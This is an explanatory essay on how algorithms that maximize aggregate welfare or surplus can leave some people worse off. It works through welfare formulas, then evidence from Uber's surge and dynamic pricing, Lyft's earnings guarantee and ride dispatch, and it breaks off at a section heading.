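# Who pays when AI optimizes aggregate welfare in heterogeneous populations

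## How a higher total can leave people worse off

Welfare economics studies how a society can share out limited resources and what makes one way of doing so better than another. Its most common measure is aggregate welfare, the sum of everyone's welfare (or, equivalently for a fixed population, the average). Economists developed it to judge taxes, public works and markets. Software now makes many similar decisions. Algorithms set taxi fares, send drivers to passengers, rank patients for donated organs and select households for aid, and companies train language models on ratings averaged over many people. In each case a designer specifies a quantity to maximize, called the objective, and a program searches for the choice that makes it as large as possible.

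If the objective is a sum, a loss to one person and a larger gain to another count together as an improvement, whoever the two people are. This would do little harm in a population of identical people, where a choice that helped one would usually help all. But real people start from different levels, want different things, and benefit by different amounts from the same thing. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2025) argues that a plain average is therefore never a neutral default. A designer who maximizes one, even the average accuracy of a prediction program, has taken a position on who should get what.

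### Three people and two policies

Suppose that three people have welfare of 9, 6 and 3, and that a government or a company can choose between two policies.

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Policy X | 16 | 7 | 1 | 24 |
| Policy Y | 9 | 7 | 5 | 21 |

Policy X adds 6 to the total and policy Y adds 3. All of X's advantage comes from the first person, who was already the best off and gains 7. The third person, who had the least, drops from 3 to 1.

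Economists call numbers of this kind utilities, but what they measure is an open question. In *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2024) groups the answers into three types. A person's welfare may consist of experiences such as pleasure and pain, the satisfaction of preferences, or goods that are valuable whatever the person feels or wants. The arithmetic works with any of these, provided that welfare can be compared between people.

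The example shows why this condition matters. If all of the third person's numbers are multiplied by four, they become 12, 4 and 20. Every comparison within that person's own life stays the same, since Y is still better than the start and X is still worse. But the total is now 27 for X and 36 for Y, which reverses the order of the policies. Adding up welfare therefore requires deciding how a unit for one person compares with a unit for another. Some economists reject such comparisons, and with them the whole method. Adler regards them as common sense but grants that how to make them is ethically contested.

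The comparison is harder when people differ. In the fullest account of welfare described in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* (Adler and Treich, 2015), a person's welfare depends on their spending, on nonmarket goods such as health and leisure, and on their own preferences among all of these. Many economic models include only spending and treat people as identical in everything else. This makes the models easier to solve but hides anyone whose needs or tastes are unusual.

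### Formulas for ranking outcomes

A social welfare function is a formula that turns everyone's individual welfare into one number, so that outcomes can be put in order. Write w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ for the welfare of n people. The utilitarian function adds them:

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

A prioritarian function counts a benefit for more the worse off its recipient is, without giving anyone absolute precedence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the general recipe: pass each person's welfare through a curve that always rises but rises ever less steeply, and then add up the results. The most popular choice of curve takes its name from the economist Anthony Atkinson, who introduced it in 1970 in work on the measurement of inequality:

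W = (w₁^(1−γ) + w₂^(1−γ) + … + wₙ^(1−γ)) / (1 − γ)

The letter γ (gamma) stands for inequality aversion. At γ = 0 the formula is the utilitarian sum again. At γ = ½ it is twice the sum of the square roots, and the doubling doesn't change how the outcomes rank. At γ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the sum of the natural logarithms replaces it. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, considers it a major merit of Atkinson's approach that it makes the value judgement explicit, as a number that others can dispute.

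Maximin ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person alone:

W = the smallest of w₁, w₂, …, wₙ

Applied to the three people, the formulas give these scores:

| | Start | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (γ = 0) | 18 | 24 | 21 |
| Sum of square roots (γ = ½) | 7.18 | 7.65 | 7.88 |
| Sum of logarithms (γ = 1) | 5.09 | 4.72 | 5.75 |
| Maximin | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Only the sum ranks X first, and Y overtakes it at a γ of about 0.37. The square roots still rank X above the start, 7.65 against 7.18, so if Y were not available, a mildly prioritarian government would adopt X and let the third person fall to 1. X ranks below doing nothing only when γ is about 0.77 or higher. Priority for the worse off is thus a matter of degree, and a small amount does not guarantee that the worst-off person ends up better off.

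γ affects each person's welfare weight, which is how much one extra unit of benefit to that person counts in the social total. In the Atkinson form the weight is w^(−γ). At the start the first person has three times the welfare of the third, so a small benefit to the third person counts about 1.7 times as much as the same benefit to the first when γ is ½, three times as much when γ is 1, and nine times when γ is 2.

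Another way is to ask how much of a transfer can be lost before it stops being an improvement. Suppose the first person gives up 2 units for the third, and some may be lost on the way. Under the utilitarian sum, the transfer does harm if anything is lost and makes no difference if all 2 units arrive. With square roots, it is an improvement if more than about 1.35 units arrive, and with logarithms, if more than about 0.86 do. Under maximin, it is an improvement if anything arrives at all. Adler uses leaky transfers like this to place prioritarianism between an extreme that ignores distribution and one that ignores the overall amount of welfare.

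Under maximin, raising the first person's welfare from 9 to 16 without changing anyone else's would not count as an improvement, because the minimum would still be 3. A refinement called leximin fixes this. If the worst-off people in two outcomes are equally well off, it compares the second worst off, and so on. The Atkinson ranking approaches leximin as γ grows without limit.

Machine-learning researchers also use other formulas. Rosenfeld and Xu list the geometric mean, or Nash welfare, which multiplies the utilities of n people together and takes the n-th root. It ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum of logarithms. They also list the average utility minus a penalty for variance, a measure of how widely utilities are spread. This score can fall when one person gains and nobody loses, which cannot happen with an Atkinson function. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of variance, the three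 people score 5.4 at the start. If the first person's utility rises to 16 and the others' stay the same, the score falls to about 5.2.

One weakness of the Atkinson form, which the philosopher Nebel stresses in *Utils and Shmutils* (2021), is that it cannot handle negative welfare. If the third person's welfare under policy X were −1, there would be no real square root to add. Shifting the scale upwards does not solve the problem, because it can change the ranking. Adding 10 to every number in the example leaves all the gains and losses as they were, but the sum of the square roots now favours X, by 12.54 to 12.35. The same shift never changes which policy has the higher total welfare. Anyone who uses the Atkinson form must therefore say what a welfare of zero means. That choice is substantive because, as Adler and Treich explain, the weight on a person's welfare grows without limit as that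 person approaches zero.

### Pareto improvements, compensation and envy

Some tests don't involve adding up welfare. A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Policy Y passes this test because, compared with the start, the second person gains 1, the third gains 2 and the first loses nothing. Policy X fails because it leaves the third person worse off. The test is hard to object to, but few large policies can pass it.

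An algorithm that maximizes total welfare may fail to benefit everyone even when another algorithm would. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) models a program that, like a film or route recommender, cuts a long list of options down to a short one and leaves the final choice to the user. Users differ in their tastes and sometimes misjudge their own. The paper compares two goals: maximizing the utilitarian sum over all types of user, and "uplift", which requires every type to do better with the program than without it. A program that maximizes the sum never uses randomness, but in some populations only a program with some randomness achieves uplift. This is easiest to see when each user values just one option. A user whose option is missing from a fixed shortlist gets nothing from the program, whereas a shortlist that varies gives that user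 a chance of finding it.

The compensation test, also called the Kaldor-Hicks test after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, is weaker than the Pareto test. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. The test normally works in money, since nobody can hand over welfare directly, but suppose the three people can pass their units to one another without waste. Under policy X the winners gain 8 units between them and the third person loses 2. If the first person gave the third 2 units, the result would be 14, 7 and 3, a Pareto improvement on the start. A larger total is attractive because it leaves more to share, so the first person could instead give 4 units. That would produce 12, 7 and 5, which is better than policy Y for the first person and no worse for the others.

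But the test doesn't require the sharing to happen. X passes even if nothing is transferred and the third person is left with 1. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, notes that Hicks did not recommend that compensation always be paid, although he did want reformers to spell out which tax changes or other measures would provide it. Lozada gives a harsher example in *CBA Generalized*. The test counts a theft as an improvement if the thief is rich enough that he could have paid the owner a price that left them both better off, even though he pays nothing. Much of the case for maximizing totals depends on whether taxes can be relied on to turn possible compensation into actual compensation, which is a separate dispute.

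A division can be envy-free, meaning that nobody would rather have another person's share than their own, and still be very unequal in welfare. Envy depends on how each person values the others' shares, which can't be worked out from the welfare numbers alone. If 16, 7 and 1 were amounts of cash, and everyone liked cash equally, the second and third persons would envy the first, and only an equal split would be envy-free. But the first person's 16 could instead come from a piano, and the third person's 1 from an old bicycle. If the third person could not play the piano and did not want to sell it, they might envy nobody and still be badly off.

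### What people would pay and what they gain

Companies and governments seldom observe welfare, but they can observe or estimate what people are willing to pay. From this they can calculate surplus, which is the gain from a trade, measured in money. A buyer's surplus is the most the buyer would have paid minus the price. A seller's surplus is the payment minus the least the seller would have accepted. Maximizing total surplus can give a good to a different person than maximizing total welfare would.

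Suppose one taxi is available and two people want it. One has an income of 20,000 a year and would pay at most 8 for the ride. The other has an income of 100,000 and would pay at most 20. The driver would accept 5. The total surplus is 15 if the richer person rides and 3 if the poorer person does. The fare doesn't change these totals because it only moves money between rider and driver. A system that maximizes surplus therefore sends the taxi to the richer person, and any fare between 8 and 20 achieves this without income data.

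The most a person would pay for the ride is the amount whose loss would exactly cancel out its benefit, so the ride's utility equals the utility of that much money. A common assumption is that the utility of money is logarithmic, which means that a 1% rise in income adds the same utility for everyone. For the poorer person, the ride's utility is the difference between the logarithms of 20,000 and 19,992, or about 0.0004. For the richer person, it is the difference between the logarithms of 100,000 and 99,980, or about 0.0002. The ride therefore does the poorer person about twice as much good, even though they would pay less than half as much for it.

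Willingness to pay combines how much people want something with how much money they have, so it still carries information about how much they want it. If the richer person were rushing to a hospital and would pay more than 40 for the taxi, an allocation based on logarithmic utility would also give it to them.

The result also depends on how fast the value of extra money falls as income rises. Economists measure this by an elasticity, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and 0 if an extra pound is worth the same to everyone. In the taxi example, the ride does more good for the poorer person at any elasticity above about 0.57. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, part of the British government's manual for appraising public projects, assumes a value of 1.0 and mentions other estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. At 1.5, the ride would do about four and a half times as much good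 for the poorer person as for the richer one.

None of this requires giving priority to the worse off. Maximising total utility is enough to send the taxi to the poorer person, because money does more for people who have little. A prioritarian would also give extra weight to the poorer person's utility if that person is worse off overall. The two adjustments are easy to confuse because both favour the poor, but the first rests on a claim about what money does for people, and the second on a moral judgement about whose welfare matters more.

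Traditional cost-benefit analysis ranks policies by the unweighted sum of their money values to the people affected, without either adjustment. The Kaldor-Hicks test is also unweighted. Appalachian State University's *Zerbe and Bellas*, a teaching outline of a textbook chapter on the subject, lists a constant marginal utility of income as one of the test's characteristics, meaning that an extra dollar counts the same whoever receives it. Some governments correct for this with distributional weights, which multiply the gains and losses of poorer people by a larger number before adding them up. In the taxi example, the logarithmic weight on the poorer person's money would be five times the weight on the richer person's. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, a commentary on the latest edition of the Green Book, welcomes a firmer instruction to use such weights where they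 are relevant. Adler accepts them as an approximation to some social welfare functions, one that gets less reliable as the changes in people's lives get larger.

### What was maximized, for whom and compared with what

Designers often describe a system as welfare-maximizing when it maximizes surplus, profit or some proxy that is easier to measure. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld, 2026) is a good example. It treats correct predictions as a scarce good, because a prediction program is never right about everyone. Ordinary training maximizes the number of correct predictions. The paper's method aims to maximize their value, since a correct medical or career prediction may be worth far more to one person than to another. People would exaggerate that value if simply asked, so the method holds an auction. The people whose data train the program submit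 bids, and the program gives more weight to getting the higher bidders right. Anyone whose bid changed their prediction from wrong to right pays the smallest bid that would have been enough.

In a test on income data from a US census survey, correct predictions were given a higher value for one of two groups. Maximizing welfare raised the total value by up to 23% and cut accuracy by up to 21%. The high-value group received more correct predictions and the low-value group fewer, so, as under policy X, the total rose while an identifiable group ended up worse off.

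The values in that test were simulated. In a real auction they would come from bids, and if the bids were in money, the total would be surplus, as with the taxi. Sadi and colleagues concede that some users may lack the means to bid what a correct prediction is worth to them. They suggest the system could subsidize the payments or charge users in some form other than money.

The goals of commercial platforms may be even further from welfare. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that many platforms seek revenue, which a company can raise by encouraging overuse as well as by serving its users better. Identifying who loses from a system therefore requires knowing whether it maximized utility, surplus, profit, or a stand-in such as accuracy or clicks.

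It also has to be clear whose welfare the total counts. A total may cover riders but not drivers, or existing customers but not the people a high price has driven away. In the accuracy auction, only people in the training data ever pay, and usually only a handful of them do, while everyone who later uses the program gets the better predictions for free.

Finally, who counts as worse off depends on the counterfactual, the alternative with which the system is compared. Suppose that taxis used to charge everyone 6 and that the poorer rider reached the car first, gaining a surplus of 2. An algorithm then raises the fare to 10. The richer rider takes the car and gains 10, the driver gains 4, and the poorer rider loses 2. Had the old fare been 9, the poorer rider would not have bought the ride and so would lose nothing from the change. The comparison also matters for the three people in the first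 example. If policy X replaces policy Y, the third person loses 4, twice as much as when X is introduced from the starting position. If Y replaces X, the first person loses 7 instead.

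## Uber's fares: surge pricing in Houston and variable pay in Britain

Uber runs an app that matches passengers with nearby drivers and sets the fare. With surge pricing, Uber raises the fare when free drivers are scarce and lowers it again when demand falls. The usual alternative is uniform pricing, with fixed rates for distance and time regardless of demand. Higher fares at busy times send cars to the people who will pay most for them, as in the taxi example. But they also affect how long everyone waits, how many drivers work and what Uber charges during the rest of the week, so we can't tell who gains and who loses by comparing fares alone.

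### How the surge multiplier works

*Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2020) describes the system Uber used in Houston in the spring of 2017. Every trip had a base fare of a $2.30 booking fee, a fixed charge of $1.00, $0.87 a mile and $0.11 a minute. Uber then multiplied everything except the booking fee by a surge multiplier. It divided central Houston into 1,681 hexagons, each about 400 metres across. Every two minutes, the algorithm set a new multiplier for each hexagon, using the number of free drivers nearby and the number of people who had just opened the app. About 78% of the people who opened the app saw a multiplier of 1, which meant no surge, and very few saw one above 3.

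The average base fare was $10.65. At a surge multiplier of 1.5, the same trip cost $14.83. Uber kept the booking fee and, on average, 26.3% of the rest, so the surge raised Uber's commission as well as the driver's pay, which went from $6.15 to $9.23.

A higher fare deters some people from travelling and attracts drivers to the places where they are needed. Lu, Frazier and Kislev (2018), in *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver Partners*, confirmed the effect on drivers by using a fault that hid the surge map from drivers with iPhones but not from those with Android phones. Seeing the map explained between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves and drew them towards areas with higher prices.

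### Gains for riders, losses for drivers

The final version of the Houston study appeared in *Econometrica* as Castillo's *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (2025). It uses Uber's records to model the city's riders, drivers and matching system, and simulates the same market under a uniform price. The records cover about half a million trips over three and a half weeks, when Uber had no ride-hailing competitor in Houston.

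The model requires an estimate of how people respond to fares, but raw data are misleading because fares rise just when people most want to travel. Castillo avoided this problem by using the algorithm's rounding. The algorithm calculated a precise multiplier and then rounded it, usually to the nearest tenth, so two groups of riders in almost identical conditions could see different prices. To measure the response to waiting, Castillo compared riders in the same hexagon during the same two minutes. Their waits could differ because one driver was just down the street while another had to go round the block.

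The published estimates are shares of gross revenue. Multiplying them by the average fare of about $12 implied by the 2020 draft gives a rough dollar amount per trip.

| | Effect of surge pricing, % of gross revenue | Approximate effect per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Riders | +3.57 | +43 cents |
| Drivers | −0.98 | −12 cents |
| Uber's current profit | −0.50 | −6 cents |
| Total welfare | +2.15 | +26 cents |

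The three parts don't quite add up to the total. In the 2020 draft, the small remainder was a change in sales tax. Earlier versions estimated larger gains for riders and larger losses for drivers. The 2019 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who benefits from Uber surge pricing?* (2019), put the riders' gain at 6.52% and the drivers' loss at 1.63%. In Castillo's dissertation, *Essays on the economics of ride hailing*, the figures were 6.97% and 1.97%. The sizes therefore depend on details of the model, but in every version riders gained while drivers and Uber lost.

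"Welfare" here means surplus, so a dollar counts the same whoever receives it. A government that used distributional weights would give drivers' losses more weight, because drivers in Houston earned only slightly more than the minimum wage after their driving costs. On the published figures, the total would turn negative only if a driver's dollar counted more than about 3.2 times as much as anyone else's. With logarithmic utility, drivers would need to have less than a third of the income of the people who gain. Some riders may have incomes that high, but it is unlikely that all of them do.

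Riders at every income level gain in the published study. The 2020 draft, which estimates a rider's income from their home neighbourhood, found that low-income riders gained the most and the highest-income riders gained almost nothing. Among drivers, those who work long hours lose the most, especially women. Long hours probably matter, according to the draft, because surge pricing raised earnings at busy times and lowered them at quiet times, and someone who drives all day can't avoid the quiet times. The draft did not compare women with men.

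### Why riders gain more than drivers

Surge pricing shortens riders' wait for a pickup and drivers' wait between trips, because cars are more often where the passengers are. In the 2020 draft, drivers saved about five times as many minutes per trip as riders, but the riders' saving was worth more. Castillo values a driver's minute at what the driver earns, and a rider's minute at what riders will pay to avoid waiting, which averaged $2.63, or nearly $160 an hour. The figure may be high because some riders are late for a flight or a meeting, or because several are sharing the car, but it probably also includes business travellers spending their employer's money. Castillo reran the model with lower values for riders' time and still found that riders gained and drivers lost.

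Surge pricing also changes who gets a car. If the price is uniform and drivers are scarce, the cars go to whoever happens to be near one. A higher fare makes some of them drop out and leaves the cars for riders who will pay more. This increases rider surplus, though partly because richer riders can pay more. Drivers gain nothing from this reallocation, because one passenger is worth about as much to them as another, and in 2017 the app didn't tell them the destination before the pickup.

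The remaining effect comes through the average fare. If fares are too low for the demand, the app runs out of nearby drivers and sends distant ones. These drivers spend their time travelling to pickups instead of carrying passengers, which makes free drivers even scarcer. Economists call this a wild-goose chase. Since it hurts everyone, a company limited to one price would set that price high enough to prevent it at busy times, and charge the same price at quiet times. In the 2020 draft, the best uniform multiplier for riders was about 1.25. With surge pricing, Uber can leave the multiplier at 1 for most trips and raise it only when necessary. Riders therefore pay less on average, and drivers and Uber, who share the fare, receive less.

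Uber chose a system that reduces its own profit, and Castillo's explanation is that the company was not trying to maximize current profit. Fares in Houston were well below the level that would have done so and almost exactly at the level that maximized rider surplus, which makes sense for a company that wants to attract and keep customers. Fares at that level did not maximize total welfare, which would have been highest with an average multiplier of 1.35 to 1.4.

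Riders gain much less from surge pricing than from having the service at all. *Ride Hailing and Urban Transportation*, a review of the research, cites an estimate that riders get $1.60 of surplus for every dollar they spend on UberX, the company's standard service. Castillo puts the gain from surge pricing at less than four cents per dollar.

### The price that would replace surge pricing

Honolulu, New Delhi and Singapore have all banned or capped surge pricing. Whether this helps drivers depends on what the company may charge instead. Castillo estimated in a 2020 draft that if a city banned surge pricing and held the uniform fare at the old average, total welfare would fall by about 6.4% of gross revenue. Riders would bear most of the loss, but drivers and Uber would also lose slightly. If the city let Uber choose the uniform fare, Uber would raise it. The fall in total welfare would then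 be only 1.59%, and drivers and Uber would be better off than under surge pricing. The published study's finding that drivers lose from surge pricing also rests on the assumption that Uber sets the overall price level.

The result for drivers also depends on how strongly riders respond to lasting changes in price. Using one-week discounts that Uber had offered in Latin American cities, Castillo estimated that a 1% increase in price reduced the number of trips by about 0.63%. Uber's internal models assumed a 1.2% reduction. When Castillo used 1% instead of 0.63%, surge pricing benefited drivers by about 1% of gross revenue. With more price-sensitive riders, drivers gained less from the higher uniform fare, and the time they saved under surge pricing outweighed that gain.

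Drivers also respond to pay, which limits how much any change in fares can help or hurt them. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, studied Uber's fare increases. Drivers earned more per trip and, at first, more per hour, so they worked longer hours. After about eight weeks the gain in hourly earnings had disappeared, mainly because drivers spent less of their time with passengers. Castillo's model includes a similar response. In the model, surge pricing costs drivers 1.70% of gross revenue if a 1% rise in hourly earnings increases the supply of drivers by 0.6%, but only 0.29% if it increases supply by 1.8%.

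The Houston study is therefore stronger evidence that riders gain than that drivers lose. Competition could change both results. A rider who sees a high fare on Uber can now open another app, and a driver can work for several companies at once, but neither was possible in the city Castillo's data come from.

### Part-time and full-time drivers in China

Surge pricing began in the Chinese city of Guangzhou in October 2019 and reached nearby Shenzhen two months later. UCLA Anderson Review's *Surge Pricing's Benefits Go to a Subset of Ride-Hailing Drivers* summarizes a study by Wei Miao and four colleagues that used this gap to compare drivers in the two cities. The average driver's weekly revenue rose by nearly 14% in Guangzhou, but only because drivers worked more days. Their revenue per day fell.

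Drivers could pick out the trips with surge fares and ignore the rest, which raised their earnings. But the surge fares also attracted other drivers. About 20% more drivers worked at peak hours than in Shenzhen, and each completed fewer trips and covered less distance. On an average day, drivers lost more to the extra competition than they gained from the higher fares.

Part-time drivers could make up for this by working on more days, and they chose times when a surge was likely. Most full-time drivers had no spare days. Tang, in *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?*, an article by one of the study's authors, gives the results for each group:

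| | Change in hours | Change in weekly earnings | Implied change per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time drivers | −2% | −7.8% | about −6% |
| Part-time drivers | +17% | +21.3% | about +4% |

Most of the part-timers' gain was thus payment for extra work, and they gave up leisure or other jobs to earn it, so the gain overstates how much better off they were. The full-timers' loss agrees with Castillo's finding about long hours. It was measured after an actual change in prices, but a comparison of two cities can't rule out every other difference between them as a cause.

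### Separating pay from fares in Britain

In Houston, a driver whose passenger paid more also earned more. Uber once had a similar arrangement in Britain, where it charged passengers by distance and time and kept 20% of the fare, later raised to 25%. In February 2023 it introduced what it calls dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had extended the system to the whole country. The passenger's price and the driver's fee now vary independently from trip to trip, based on the place, the time, the probability that someone will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Drivers also stopped seeing what their passengers had paid.

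Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, studied the effects using drivers' own records. British law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, helped 258 drivers obtain their data from Uber and share them with the researchers. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

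Drivers' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell 14%, from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. These figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs, and they count all the time drivers were logged in and available, which is how an employment tribunal defined their working time. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger. By that definition, pay fell 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91.

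Roughly four-fifths of the drop in hourly pay came from drivers spending more of their time waiting. Dividing one set of figures by the other shows that the time Uber counts as work shrank from about 60% of drivers' available hours to about 53%. In most months since the start of 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers. Uber doesn't pay for this time, so it can offer passengers faster pickups by having more drivers on the road, and the drivers bear the cost.

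Because changes in who was driving could distort these averages, Binns and colleagues also looked at 114 drivers who had worked throughout the year before and the year after. Of these, 93 earned less per hour in the second year and 21 earned more. The group's average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, or 8%. Binns and colleagues describe this as a larger drop than in the whole sample, but by their own figures it is smaller. They don't state whether they adjusted these two amounts for inflation. If they didn't, the real fall was greater than 8%.

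The 93 and the 21 had earned similar amounts before the change. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study that finds drivers see drop* (2025) reported that the drivers who gained were mainly newer or part-time. However, the researchers found no clear difference in hours or years of experience among the 114, whereas the studies of Houston and Guangzhou did. The drivers who gained tended to accept more of the trips they were offered, and more of their trips paid them about 76% of the fare. Both differences were small and leave much of the divergence in earnings unexplained.

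Dynamic pricing also made drivers' experience less useful for predicting their pay, at least for a time. Binns and colleagues trained a program to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 facts about it, such as its length and the time of day. On their scale, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A program trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022. One trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, far worse than guessing the average. But one trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips, so the new pattern was stable enough for drivers to learn eventually.

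### How a stable average hid a smaller share

Uber said that its cut had remained stable, and the drivers' share of the fare, averaged over trips, was still 75%. But the median share, which half of all trips fall below, was only 71%. Suppose that a driver makes five trips and receives 60%, 65%, 71%, 79% and 100% of the fares. The median is 71%, but the mean is 75% because the two highest shares offset the three trips on which the driver gets less than before. In the British data, the driver sometimes received more than the passenger had paid, so Uber made a loss on the trip, and sometimes received less than half the fare.

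An average of percentages also doesn't account for the size of the fares. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another pays £30. If Uber takes 25% of each fare, it keeps £10 and the driver gets £30. If Uber takes 10% of the small fare and 40% of the large one, its average cut is still 25%, but it keeps £13 and the driver gets £27.

Binns and colleagues found that Uber took a higher percentage of the fare on more expensive trips, and that drivers earned less per minute of driving on those trips. A University of Oxford press release, *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025), presented Uber's higher commission on expensive trips as one of the main findings. After paying the driver, Uber kept an average of £11.70 per hour of trip time under dynamic pricing, up 38% from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022.

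The 38% probably overstates the effect of the new system. The earlier period includes the worst of the pandemic and a year in which Uber's commission was still 20%. The paper doesn't mention adjusting the two amounts for inflation, and it doesn't subtract Uber's costs other than drivers' pay. The change in how Uber divides each fare is better established, because under the old system Uber's percentage did not vary from trip to trip.

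### What the British evidence can support

The sample is small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain, and the drivers in it volunteered. Drivers who ask a campaigning organisation for help with their data may be more likely to have had trouble with Uber. According to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Worker Info Exchange commissioned the study. Binns and colleagues describe the organisation as a partner that helped design the research.

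They also acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing at the same time. Some drivers they interviewed blamed the longer waits on a wave of recruitment, which could have reduced hourly pay even under the old system. The study has no comparison like the one in Shenzhen, where drivers carried on for a while under the old prices. It also can't determine whether total welfare rose or fell, because drivers' records don't measure how much passengers gained from quicker pickups.

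Uber responded that it did "not recognise the figures". It told TaxiPoint that its British drivers had earned more than £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up from a year earlier, and that each driver gets a weekly summary of how Uber divided the fares. Neither point contradicts the study, because total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or they work longer, and a weekly summary does not show Uber's cut of each trip. Uber also said it guarantees every driver at least the national living wage, the legal minimum for adults, as GPA's *[UK] Uber drivers’ earnings cut after changes to ‘dynamic pricing’ algorithm* reports. How much this protects drivers depends on whether the guarantee covers the hours they spend waiting.

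### A guaranteed share at Lyft

Lyft, Uber's main American rival, tried a partial remedy in February 2024. It guaranteed drivers at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week, after deducting taxes and other outside fees. It also began showing them what the passenger had paid for each ride and how much Lyft had kept. Because the guarantee applies to the week's total rather than to an average of percentages, it can compensate drivers for the pattern seen in Britain. Under such a guarantee, the driver who received £27 out of £40, or 67.5%, would be due another £1.

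Lyft introduced the policy in Los Angeles and other large markets three months before the rest of the country. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) used the delay to measure the policy's effects, with Lyft data on 47 million rides in Los Angeles and two neighbouring markets. The policy increased drivers' hours by 8.6% to 33.3%, depending on the method. The lowest estimate comes from the strictest comparison, which followed 1,335 regular Los Angeles drivers and compared their hours with their own hours a year earlier. Lyft's revenue per driver hour also rose, so the company did not fund the guarantee by taking in less money.

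Some groups of drivers responded much more than others. The figures below come from the broadest comparison, which gave the largest effects, so the differences between groups are more informative than the size of each group's response.

| Drivers before the policy | Increase in weekly hours |
|---|---|
| Received less than 70% in at least one week | 41.7% |
| Always received more than 70% | 30.7% |
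| Steady hourly earnings | 37.8% |
| Volatile hourly earnings | 3.0% (not statistically significant) |
| Full-time | 45.9% |
| Part-time | 36.3% |
| Drove luxury cars | 13.7% |

Among drivers grouped by past share, those who had sometimes received less than 70% had the most to gain from the guarantee and increased their hours the most. But drivers who had always received more also worked much longer. They could not expect extra money from the guarantee, so they were probably responding to the new information or the reassurance of a minimum. Drivers with steady earnings also responded strongly, which fits this explanation if they value predictability, though Li and colleagues admit that their evidence for this is tenuous. Full-time drivers, the group that surge pricing hurt in Guangzhou, responded more than part-timers.

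Longer hours suggest that drivers liked the policy, but they don't show how much better off it made them. The estimated rise in hourly earnings is 18% in the strictest comparison and much higher in the others, but two features of the data make these figures unreliable as a measure of pay. Hours are counted only from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger, so they leave out the waiting that caused most of the fall in Britain. The averages also count weeks without work as zero earnings. A driver who earns $30 an hour one week and doesn't work the next has an average of $15. If the same driver works both weeks at $30 an hour, the average doubles without any increase in pay.

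Drivers may have shifted some of the extra hours from other companies. In preliminary results, drivers who also worked for rival apps increased their Lyft hours more than drivers who didn't. The new information also raised the share of trips that began in high-demand areas by 17% and the share at peak times by 7%. Waiting times fell by about 3% in the busiest parts of Los Angeles. Li and colleagues also found that the supply of drivers became slightly more unequal across the region, so passengers in quieter districts may have had fewer cars available.

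## Assigning rides: total earnings against equal earnings

A driver earns a fare only if the platform offers them the trip. Even when fares are fixed, dispatch, the process of assigning requests to cars, can give one driver a full day's work and leave another waiting.

### Matching drivers and riders in rounds

*Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft I* (2026) describes a typical system. In each short cycle, the platform collects the open requests and free drivers, matches them and sends out offers. To choose the matches, it scores every possible pair of driver and request, for example by the value of the trip or the negative of the distance to the pickup. It then looks for a maximum-weight matching, which is the set of pairs with the highest total score in which no driver or request appears twice.

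The assignment with the shortest total driving distance may not be best for each rider. Suppose rider 1 is 1 km from driver A and 2 km from driver B, while rider 2 is 2 km from A and 6 km from B. Sending A to rider 1 and B to rider 2 takes 7 km of driving in total. Swapping the drivers cuts the total to 4 km, but rider 1 waits longer.

Over many rounds, a small difference in position can lead to a large difference in earnings. Suppose one request arrives per round, and every trip is 6 km long and starts and ends in the town centre. Driver P waits in the centre, 1 km from each new passenger, and driver Q waits in a suburb 5 km away. If a driver's gain is the length of the trip minus the distance to the pickup, P would gain 5 from the first trip and Q would gain 1. P gets the trip, returns to the centre and is the better match again. After ten rounds P has 50 and Q has nothing. If Q got the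 first trip instead, Q would end up in the centre and the two could take turns. P would finish with 25 and Q with 21. The total would be 8% lower, and the first passenger would wait longer.

Drivers may still be better off than they would be without central dispatch. *What Drives the Efficiency in Ridesharing Markets?* (Al-Chanati and Iyer, 2021) models the Austin market and finds that matching through an app raised the surplus of riders, drivers and the platform at all times of day. Those described as losers in this section are worse off than they would be if the same trips were assigned another way.

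### Giving the next trip to whoever has earned least

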